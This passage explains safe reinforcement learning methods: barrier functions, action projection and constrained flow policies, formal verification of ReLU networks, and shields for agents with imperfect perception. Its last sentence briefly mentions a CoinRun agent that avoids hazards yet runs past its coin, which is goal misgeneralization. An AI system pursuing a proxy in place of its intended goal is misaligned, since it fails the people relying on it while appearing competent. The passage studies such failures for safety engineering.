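h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ)

with η between 0 and 1. After t steps, h is at least (1 − η)ᵗ times its starting value, so it can never become negative. In continuous time, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh for a positive constant α.

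Suppose h is a slow robot's distance from a wall in metres and η is 0.2. Two metres away, the robot must stay at least 1.6 metres from the wall, so it can move forward by at most 0.4 metres. Its next move can be at most 0.32 metres. A fast car can't stop at once, so its barrier function must subtract the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the strongest possible braking. At 20 metres per second with b = 8, the braking distance is 25 metres. Finding a suitable function is much harder for a walking robot, because some action must always satisfy the condition within the limits of its motors.

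If the policy outputs a forbidden action, a projection replaces it with the closest permitted one. The robot above would move 0.4 metres whether the policy's output was 0.5 or 5, so a gradient calculated through the projection doesn't favour either output. With several motors, finding the closest permitted action usually means solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, avoid this by transforming every action into the permitted range. If the robot can move between −1 and 0.4 metres, a suitable function is

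f(a) = −0.3 + 0.7 tanh(a)

Any number the network produces becomes a permitted action, and different numbers become different actions, so the gradient is never exactly zero. Each rule has its own transformation, and a person can see how each transformation changed the action.

The method was tested on a point moving around obstacles while keeping its battery above 20%. A battery transformation pulled the action towards a charging station, and an obstacle transformation then moved it into the collision-free range. Over three training runs, the agent learned as quickly as one without rules and hardly ever broke them. An agent trained with large penalties learned to follow the rules but not to do the task well.

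The method requires knowing which actions each rule permits in every state. Each rule's permitted actions must form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. Only the rule enforced by the last transformation is certain to be satisfied. For example, if the battery rule requires a move of 0.2 to 0.3 metres, the function above turns a move in that range into one of −0.16 to −0.10 metres, which breaks the battery rule even though the original move satisfied both rules. The network that produces the initial action also remains opaque.

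### Proving facts about a neural policy

A proof about the network itself could make some of these checks unnecessary. Most verification programs handle networks built from units that output max(0, x). Suppose a tiny network brakes whenever

y = max(0, 20 − x) − max(0, 10 − x)

is positive, where x is the gap to the car ahead in metres. We want to prove that it brakes at every gap up to 15 metres. Over this range, the first term lies between 5 and 20 and the second between 0 and 10, which shows only that y is at least −5. The program therefore splits the range where the second unit switches off. Up to 10 metres, y is always 10. From 10 to 15 metres, y is 20 − x, which is at least 5. The network therefore always brakes.

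Each unit can double the number of cases to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. They proved, for example, that most of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Newer programs can verify much larger image networks, but usually only against tiny changes to a given image. A rule such as "brake for pedestrians" is hard to verify on images because nobody can define a pedestrian as a range of pixel values.

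These proofs need no model of the world because they cover only the network's response to an input. A proof that the aircraft never collide would also require a model of how both move, as with the decision tree for Pong. The program would have to calculate every position they could reach after one step, feed them all back into the network and repeat. Approximation errors grow with each step, so such proofs often cover only short periods.

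If the environment has few enough states, a tool such as COOL-MC can run the network in each reachable state and calculate the exact probability of an accident. Whether this is feasible depends much more on the number of states than on the size of the network. Engineers can also use verification to find where a shield is necessary. A 2024 method by Davide Corsi and colleagues activates the shield only in regions where verification has not ruled out unsafe behaviour.

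### Where the guarantees end

A guarantee about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. If the robot's brakes wear out, it may need five tiles to stop instead of the four the model predicts, and the shield will allow actions that lead to a fall. Confidence intervals account for limited data but not for changes after the data were collected.

A shield also needs the current state, which may come from a neural network that sometimes misreads camera images. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses labelled examples to estimate how often the network misreads each state. Its shield keeps a range of probabilities for the true state and allows an action only if it is likely enough to be safe across the whole range.

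Suppose the probability that a path is clear is between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera system reports "clear" 70% to 90% of the time when the path is clear and 20% to 40% of the time when it is blocked. After a "clear" report, the lowest possible probability is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. A shield that requires at least 0.6 would not let the robot drive on. The calculation was too slow for the largest of their test problems, and a faster version based on sampling lacks the guarantee. If the examples all come from clear days, the error rates may also be wrong in fog.

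*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) presents a method that doesn't need a precise model of these errors. The method is meant to give a local guarantee that a safe way to continue will very likely exist after each permitted action. As with the icy tiles, this doesn't limit the total risk.

A policy trained with a shield may never become safe on its own. In Goodall's experiments, the learned policy was still unsafe without its shield at the end of training, so switching the shield off or using the policy on another robot would be dangerous. A shield also enforces only the rule someone wrote, so one that kept the CoinRun agent away from every hazard would not stop it from running past the coin.
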